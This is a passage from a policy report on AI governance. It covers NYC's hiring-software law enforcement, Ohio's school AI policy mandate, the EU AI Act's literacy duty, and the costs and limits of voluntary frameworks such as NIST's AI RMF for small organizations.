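In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the law's first two years and called the city's enforcement ineffective. Auditors called the city's 311 hotline to test how it handled complaints about hiring software. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

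The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, on issues such as auditor independence and data quality. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department had picked the companies from published lists of those that had posted audits. It was therefore checking employers that had at least tried to comply, and those that posted nothing were less likely to be checked.

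The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. Because of the null compliance problem, one would expect it to see no such evidence whether or not employers were breaking the law. The department accepted most of the recommendations but declined to find out why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported. Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the state's auditors concluded that it may enforce the law proactively.

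Employers had little incentive to comply despite the large penalties. A violation that continued all year could in theory cost $547,500. If an audit costs $10,000 (an invented figure), it pays for itself only if the employer would otherwise have at least a 1.8% chance of paying that full amount. An employer that posted nothing in 2024 could reasonably have thought its chance was much lower.

New York City may be starting to enforce its neglected law on automated hiring tools. The department responsible has more money and staff, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to head consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert for the law firm's clients, advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. Law firms have an interest in making enforcement sound imminent, but the advice is sensible because the city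 can enforce the law without passing it again.

### Ohio's deadline for school districts

Ohio comes closest to a direct test of guidance against law, because the state tried both. In November 2024 a coalition convened by the lieutenant governor recommended that every district adopt an AI policy. The 2025 state budget then required all districts, charter schools and STEM schools to adopt one by July 1, 2026. Tennessee had passed a similar law in 2024, although news reports often call Ohio the first state to do so. By May 2026 at least seven states had such laws, according to Langreo.

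Ohio's law sets almost no requirements for what the policy must contain. The state education department had to write a model policy, and a district may adopt it unchanged. The law firm KJK points out in *Ohio’s July 1, 2026 School AI Policy Deadline* (2026) that adopting the model is enough to comply, but that the model contains no enforcement mechanism and doesn't mention software for detecting AI-written essays.

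The model policy, Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *AI in Education* (2025), bans AI tools that the district has not approved and assignments that require a tool the district can't provide. But it leaves much of the detail for districts to write later. For instance, it says the district "should specify procedures" for investigating suspected misuse, so a district that adopts the model and adds only its name still has to write those procedures.

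The deadline seems to have prompted some districts to act. Children InfoBank, a website for families, reported beforehand that many Ohio districts had no formal policy. In Tech & Learning's *Ohio Is The First State To Mandate School Districts Have A Formal AI Policy*, the chief information officer of Columbus's schools says there had never been a real push to act before the law. Columbus adopted its policy in March 2026 and went beyond the minimum by steering staff to Microsoft's Copilot instead of consumer chatbots for anything involving student data.

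Other districts didn't need a law to start writing a policy. The superintendent of Mad River Local Schools, near Dayton, told WHIO-TV that the district had spent about three years on its policy (*Ohio becomes first state to require AI policies in public schools*), so it must have started well before the mandate. A count of policies in August 2026 would overstate the law's effect because it would include Mad River's policy as well as Columbus's.

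Nobody seems to have published such a count or worked out how many districts copied the model policy. The only hint comes from a local news report, *How are central Ohio school districts implementing the state's AI policy requirement?* (Haq, 2026), which found that each district was implementing the mandate in its own way. Legislators told the state to collect data on how schools use AI, according to the Dayton Daily News. Those data could be more useful than a count of policies if the state asks teachers as well as administrators.

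Even if every district met the deadline, Ohio's law would have guaranteed only a written policy. It does not require districts to tell teachers what the board adopted, and nationally, the share of districts that report having AI guidelines is far higher than the share of teachers who report receiving formal guidance. A repeat of the national teacher survey could compare states that have these laws with states that don't. If teachers in both groups were equally likely to have received formal guidance, and had also been equally likely before the laws, the mandates would have produced mostly written policies and done little to get guidance to teachers.

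An older federal law entitles students with disabilities to an appropriate education, and parents can enforce it. In 2025 the federal appeals court that covers Ohio ruled for a dyslexic student in Tennessee who had graduated with a 3.4 grade point average but could not read. His aids included a chatbot, which wrote papers on topics he dictated, and a grammar checker, which he then ran the papers through. KJK warns that a district could adopt the model policy on time and still lose a case like this. The disability law has more force than the AI mandate because it concerns what the student learned, and because his family had a reason to sue.

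### Europe's duty to train staff

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required organizations that develop or use AI to do what they can to give their staff a sufficient level of "AI literacy," taking account of what the staff already know and how they use AI. The Act prescribes no course, exam or certificate, which suits a four-person firm but makes a violation hard to prove.

The available figures on training come from a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of what 2,973 companies worldwide disclose about AI. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that 49.4% of EU companies offered retraining or AI literacy programs, compared with 40.6% of companies elsewhere. These percentages appear to cover only the roughly 200 companies that mention the Act, and in a group that small, a nine-point gap could easily be due to chance. About half the EU companies disclosed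 no program, which is more striking, although some may train staff without publicizing it.

In November 2025, nine months after the duty took effect, the European Commission proposed lifting it from companies and having governments encourage training instead. This would replace a binding rule with something close to guidance. The proposal was part of a package of amendments that EU lawmakers negotiated in 2026.

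### Companies outside the EU that cite the Act

The same study offers some evidence that a law can have influence beyond the places it governs. Only 13% of the companies had a formal framework for governing AI. Of those, 53% referred to the EU Act, and 47% of that group had their headquarters outside the EU. That works out to about 96 companies based outside the EU that referred to the Act, or 3% of the whole sample.

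The Act probably binds many of these companies, although Hajdari writes that they have no legal obligation to follow it. In the same article, Hajdari explains that the Act applies to any organization whose AI is used in the EU, wherever the organization is based. It therefore binds a California software company that cites it and has customers in Paris. The number of companies following the Act voluntarily must be smaller than 96, but the study doesn't show by how much.

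The pattern fits commercial pressure better than admiration for European law. Technology companies make up nearly 40% of the non-EU group, and American companies make up 35%. The Foundation says the effect is concentrated where companies have the strongest market incentives. A company that wants to sell in Europe is in much the same position as a supplier whose biggest customer requires a certificate.

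A citation shows that someone at the company knows about the Act and thought it worth mentioning in public. The company may have rewritten its procedures, or its lawyers may only be monitoring developments. The study's other findings give reason to suspect the second. Only 12.4% of all the companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out how to do it.

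### When a law is worth the trouble

Supporters of binding rules can point to Columbus. A deadline puts AI on a school board's agenda, and a technology director can more easily get money for a legal duty than for a recommendation. A law also sets minimum requirements for organizations that would never have acted voluntarily. And if a law goes unenforced at first, as may have happened in New York, officials can still enforce it once their agency has more money, whereas they can't collect fines under guidance.

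These advantages depend on two conditions that the laws above only partly meet. Outsiders must be able to tell who is covered and to check what matters. Ohio's law meets the first condition because it covers every district, but the easiest thing to check is whether a document exists. New York's law requires something more useful, a test, but lets employers decide privately whether they have to do it. The city could fix part of this by requiring employers to declare what hiring software they use and to file their audits in one public place.

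One argument for guidance is speed. New York passed its law in late 2021, but it went through two rounds of rulemaking and two postponements before taking effect in July 2023. Australia replaced its voluntary AI standard after 13 months. Laws can also be dropped before anyone has to obey them, as Colorado's was. Ohio's model policy has some of the drawbacks of both laws and guidance. GovTech reported that a state official said at a meeting that the department expects to keep revising the policy. Each district that copied it will need another board vote to keep up.

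Guidance seems to avoid box-ticking mainly where nobody is watching, and there the pressure to do anything is weak too. Its defenders also say that it leads to less box-ticking because nobody has to prove anything. That is true of an owner who reads some advice and starts checking a chatbot's drafts, but less true wherever a policy impresses outsiders. Australian organizations that volunteered for a self-assessment had plenty of AI committees but too few safeguards, although no law required either.

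Guidance is a better choice than binding rules when organizations already want to act but need to know how, or when the right action depends on local judgment. A law can't supply missing expertise, so if the government required every hospital to test its AI models, an independent hospital with no analyst might file test results that nobody there understood.

For small firms, a rule is usually more likely to work if it applies to the companies that sell them software, because there are far fewer vendors than customers and vendors know how their products work. New York could not easily do this. As Wright and colleagues note, a city has power over employers within its borders but not over software companies based elsewhere, so New York put the duty on employers, who knew least about the software.

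## What does the evidence imply for voluntary AI risk frameworks?

A broad voluntary framework will probably change little in a small organization unless someone turns it into a few concrete tasks and the vendor does most of the technical work. It may do more in large companies, but nobody has measured its effect there well. The most important framework in the United States is the NIST AI RMF, which lawmakers in Texas and Colorado have used as a benchmark for careful behavior.

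### What the NIST framework contains

NIST released the framework in January 2023. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions:

- Govern covers the organization itself, including who is responsible for AI, what the rules are and how staff learn them.
- Map means working out what a particular system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- Measure means testing the system before use and monitoring it afterwards.
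- Manage means acting on the results, if necessary by switching the system off.

The functions break down into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes a result and leaves the method open. Under one, for example, the organization evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results, but the subcategory sets no sample size and no limit on acceptable differences between groups. NIST says the actions are not a checklist and lets organizations choose the ones that suit their resources. Very different organizations can therefore use the framework, but it is hard to say that any of them has failed to follow it.

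An online playbook suggests ways to achieve each result, and "profiles" adapt the framework to a technology or sector. The generative AI profile of July 2024 covers twelve areas of risk and proposes more than 200 actions, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). In April 2026 NIST published a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. It has also drafted a profile on AI and cybersecurity, which KPMG's *NIST Draft Cybersecurity Framework for AI* (2026) summarizes. None of these three profiles is specifically for schools or small firms.

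NIST is now revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). One of the 19 categories is about workforce diversity, so the numbering may change. If it does, a company that has matched its policies to the numbered list would have to check them again, though a small firm would hardly notice.

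### A certifiable standard and an international guide

ISO/IEC 42001 is the first international standard for AI management systems, according to EVS's *ISO/IEC 42001*. A management system is the set of policies, roles and reviews an organization uses to control its AI. Outside bodies can certify an organization against the standard, and ISO published requirements for these certifiers in July 2025 (ISO, 2025). Like the Joint Commission's certificate for hospitals, this certification covers an organization's processes and does not prove that a particular model works.

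The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2026) wrote *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* mainly for multinational companies. The guidance has six steps, which start with adopting policies and end with helping to put right any harm. The OECD thinks other frameworks include too little on that last step and on consulting the people affected.

The guidance also has a page on smaller firms, which says their efforts should be in proportion to their size and to the severity of the possible harm. It encourages small firms to pool resources and larger companies to help them. It also allows a firm that only uses AI to put other risks first if its AI poses no significant risks. This is sensible, but the owner of a 12-person firm with an office chatbot could fairly read it as permission to do nothing. *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, published by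 OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, argues that the guidance fails to identify many of AI's risks to people and the environment.

### Who uses these frameworks?

The most prominent figures measure whether organizations say a framework influenced them. In a survey reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 36% of organizations said ISO/IEC 42001 influenced their decisions about responsible AI, and 33% said the NIST framework did. A company could truthfully say this after borrowing one definition. Such influence is not quite the same as being aware of a framework, claiming to be aligned with it, or having someone assess the organization against it.

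The survey also leaves out most of the organizations this report is about. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) covers about 500 organizations, and its respondents were responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk or investment. Few small firms employ such a person. The smallest size band was revenue under $1 billion, and more than half the organizations in it expected to spend at least $1 million on responsible AI. The published results don't break down the use of frameworks by size. McKinsey also sells advice on the subject. The 33% figure is best treated as applying to large companies that are already interested in responsible AI.

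Results from other surveys vary with whom the researchers ask. In McKinsey's survey, 11% of organizations had no responsible AI policies. ISACA (2026) polled more than 3,400 people working in fields such as IT audit and security, and found that 25% of organizations had no active AI policy and only 38% had a formal one. IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), co-published with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, puts the share of organizations "working on" AI governance at 77%, but that phrase could cover very early work, such as a single meeting.

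Evidence on assessment is scarcer. NIST does not certify anyone against its framework. An annual survey counts certificates for ISO standards, but GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 16 standards, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not among them. The best-documented ISO/IEC 42001 certificates belong to vendors. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced one for four of its AI services in November 2024 and passed a follow-up audit a year later.

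Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of small American firms whether they have heard of the NIST framework. Most small British firms had not heard of their government's "10 Steps" cybersecurity guidance. The NIST framework is newer and more abstract, so the share of small American firms that have heard of it is probably even lower.

Organizations that do apply the NIST framework may still not control their AI any better. Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, had a language model play four jobs at a lender, from system owner to senior executive, and apply the framework to difficult cases. In 120 responses, the simulated staff usually turned the framework into tasks for their own job, but they had more trouble getting a warning to someone with the authority to act on it. The framework also suited a conventional credit-scoring model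 better than an AI assistant whose risks depended on how staff used it.

A language model also scored the answers, so these results are only hypotheses about real lenders. If they hold, small firms have one advantage, because the owner can act on a warning immediately. But many small firms use chatbots and assistants, and the framework fitted those worst.

### A rural district buys a reading tutor

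Suppose a rural district with 900 students wants to buy an AI reading tutor for 300 of them. The district has one technology coordinator, and 20 teachers would use the product. The table lists the tasks involved in applying the framework in the first year. The hours are rough estimates, since nobody seems to have published measured ones.

| Function | What the district would do | Hours |
|---|---|---|
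| Govern | List the AI tools in use and name someone responsible | 6 |
| Govern | Check privacy and disability law and write short rules | 12 |
| Govern | Prepare a one-hour training session and give it to 20 teachers | 24 |
| Map | Write down the tutor's purpose, its users and what could go wrong | 6 |
| Map | Question the vendor and read the answers | 8 |
| Measure | Try the tutor with a few of the district's own students | 16 |
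| Measure | Compare results for different groups of students | 10 |
| Measure | Check a sample of the tutor's answers every month for nine months | 18 |
| Manage | Decide whether to buy, and what would make the district stop | 4 |
| Manage | Collect and answer complaints from teachers and parents | 12 |
| Manage | Review the vendor's updates | 6 |
| | Total | 122 |

That is about three weeks of full-time work for one product, and the tasks correspond to only 18 of the 72 subcategories. If the district used five such products and did the Govern tasks once, the coordinator, who also maintains the wireless network, would need 442 hours, or 11 weeks.

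The district would learn very little from some of this work. If 15 of the 300 students are still learning English, comparing them with the rest could reveal only a huge difference. The monthly checks are also too small. If the tutor gets 5% of its answers wrong and a teacher checks 20 of them, the chance that she finds no mistakes is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If 300 districts pooled one month's checks, they would have 6,000 answers and could estimate the error rate to within about half a percentage point, assuming that mistakes were equally common everywhere.

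Only the vendor, not the district, can describe the data the tutor learned from, find out why it makes a certain mistake, or fix it. If the vendor built the tutor on another company's model, even the vendor may not know all of this. But the vendor can't decide when a teacher should overrule the tutor, or notice that a particular child has started guessing.

A 12-person firm that buys a chatbot to draft emails could sensibly cut the 122 hours to perhaps ten. The framework allows that, but the owner has to work out which ten hours of work to keep.

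### A short list of actions

The simplest improvement would be to give small deployers a short list of measures chosen for them. They already have plenty of suggestions, since the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* database holds more than 2,200 measures from 47 frameworks. For the reading tutor, the list might include having a teacher check 20 answers a month and report any mistakes to a named person.

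The British cybersecurity test suggests that clearer wording alone would hardly help, so the list should come with an interactive way to work through it. Even a short list can be hard to follow. A Northern Irish business advice page, *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26* (2026), has only three steps, but the first is to use more guidance and the third is to obtain a certificate.

Ontario's surgical checklist was short and concrete but did not clearly benefit patients, which is the best reason to doubt that a similar checklist for AI would help. People may tick off the items and stop thinking about risks that aren't listed. This should happen less with a list for one kind of product, such as reading tutors, than with a list for AI in general, but somebody would have to write many lists and keep them up to date.

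### Duties for vendors

If 1,000 districts bought the tutor and each spent 44 hours on the Measure tasks, the total would be 44,000 hours, or about 21 years of full-time work, and most of the tests would be too small to be useful. The vendor could instead run one much larger test and share the results. A vendor's design decisions can also affect students directly, as the AI tutor with guardrails showed.

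However, vendors have an interest in reporting good results, and defense contractors' assessments of their own security were sometimes badly wrong. A neutral tester would help. In July 2026 NIST announced a platform that will grade AI models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). But a good grade for a general model is weak evidence of how a tutor built on it will work with eight-year-olds.

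Vendor duties also do little about tools that staff bring in themselves. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (2026) estimates that when employees use their own AI, an organization can enforce only about a quarter of what frameworks nominally cover. That estimate depends on the researchers' own ratings of the frameworks, but the enforcement problem is real, because a school district has no contract with the company whose free chatbot a teacher uses at home.

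Finally, guidance that becomes a duty is no longer voluntary. A law or contract has to impose it, and the federal government has just dropped one such duty for developers of health software.

### A link to something the organization needs

Parrillo's interviews and the Cyber Essentials scheme both support tying guidance to something the organization needs, such as accreditation for a hospital, insurance or grants for a school district, or a contract with a large customer for a small firm.

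The danger is that the link produces only documents. A district's insurance pool could ask what the district's last monthly check found and what it did about it, rather than whether it has a policy. The district could invent an answer, but that is riskier than downloading a template policy.

Small organizations could also miss out on funding. If a state made AI grants depend on 122 hours of work, the money would go to the large districts that already have specialists. To avoid this, the state would have to keep the requirement small or pay for the help needed to meet it.

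### Feedback on an organization's own performance

Feedback has the strongest evidence of the four ideas, from the hundreds of trials with clinicians, but the typical gain was small. Even a small gain would be worth having if software could produce the feedback cheaply, for instance by telling a school each month how often staff had pasted students' names into the district's chatbot and how that compared with the best schools.

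The clinical trials relied on medical records, and most AI use leaves no comparable record. A chatbot's log can show that a teacher pasted in a name, but not whether the teacher read the answer carefully. Teachers may also see the reports as surveillance and move to personal accounts, which would improve the district's figures while making students' data less safe. Reporting totals for each school would reduce that risk, although feedback on individuals worked better in the trials.

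The four ideas work best together. Vendors and states could do the testing that needs a lot of data, leaving the district a list short enough to finish. An insurer or accreditor could then ask about the results, and feedback could help where good records exist.

### The case for broad frameworks

Defenders of the NIST framework can reply that it was meant to provide shared terms, not step-by-step instructions. If a district asks three vendors about "bias testing," it helps if all three take the term to mean the same thing. The OECD links each of its six steps to related provisions in other frameworks so that a company can do the work once and use it in several countries.

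Frameworks can also become the basis for binding rules, as NIST's security standard did for defense contracts. Legislators with no technical staff probably write better laws when they can refer to a document that engineers have debated. But a legislature can later remove a framework from its laws, as Colorado's did.

The most important defense of voluntary frameworks is that they change large firms and vendors first and reach everyone else through products. A framework could then succeed even if no small firm ever read it. This is plausible, and it is consistent with the certificates that vendors have obtained. But AWS's certificate shows that the company passed an audit, not that the standard made its products safer.

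Recent transparency scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that vendors are leading the way. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores the leading AI developers on what they disclose, rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024 and then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The biggest gaps in disclosure included training data and the effects of models after release, which is much of what a district would want to ask about. Developers disclosed less in 2025 even as voluntary frameworks were multiplying, but this doesn't show that the NIST framework failed, because disclosure might have been worse without it.

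### A trial that could answer the question

A state could find out what its guidance achieves by deciding at random who gets help first. It would recruit 300 willing rural districts, give half of them support in September and the other half the same support a year later. The support might include a short list of actions, vendors' answers to standard questions, and someone to telephone. The districts still waiting would be the comparison group during the first year. The same design would work for small clinics.

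Researchers would record awareness, written policies, practice and outcomes separately, and check practice directly. For example, they could give teachers an AI-written worksheet containing a wrong answer and count how many caught it. With permission, they could also search the logs of district-licensed chatbots for students' names. The *Cyber security longitudinal survey* already follows the same British organizations over time, but it relies on self-reports.

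The trial would have to be large, because teachers in the same district tend to behave alike. A standard formula shows how much information this costs:

Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of teachers tested in each district, and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more alike than teachers from different districts) to 1 (identical). If we guess that *ρ* is 0.05, testing 20 teachers per district gives a design effect of 1.95, so they provide about as much information as ten unrelated teachers. If 40% of teachers in the comparison group caught the error, a trial with 300 districts would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of five percentage points. A trial with 120 districts could reliably detect only improvements of about eight points or more, which is more than feedback usually achieves.

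The state could separate the effect of guidance from the effect of help by adding a third group of 150 districts that would receive only the published framework and a letter recommending it. If teachers in that group had heard of the framework but caught no more errors than teachers in the comparison group, the state would know that publishing it was not enough.

Reading scores or an independent check of the tutor's answers would be safer outcome measures than a count of complaints. Districts that received help might report more AI mistakes simply because their staff had learned to look for them. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* similarly warns that organizations can report only the breaches they have detected.

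The trial would miss any benefit that came through vendors, since a safer product would reach all the districts at once. Researchers could look for that benefit by recording the default settings and published test results of widely used products before and after NIST releases its revised framework. This comparison would be weaker evidence than the trial, because products change for many other reasons, but it would show whether the products had improved.
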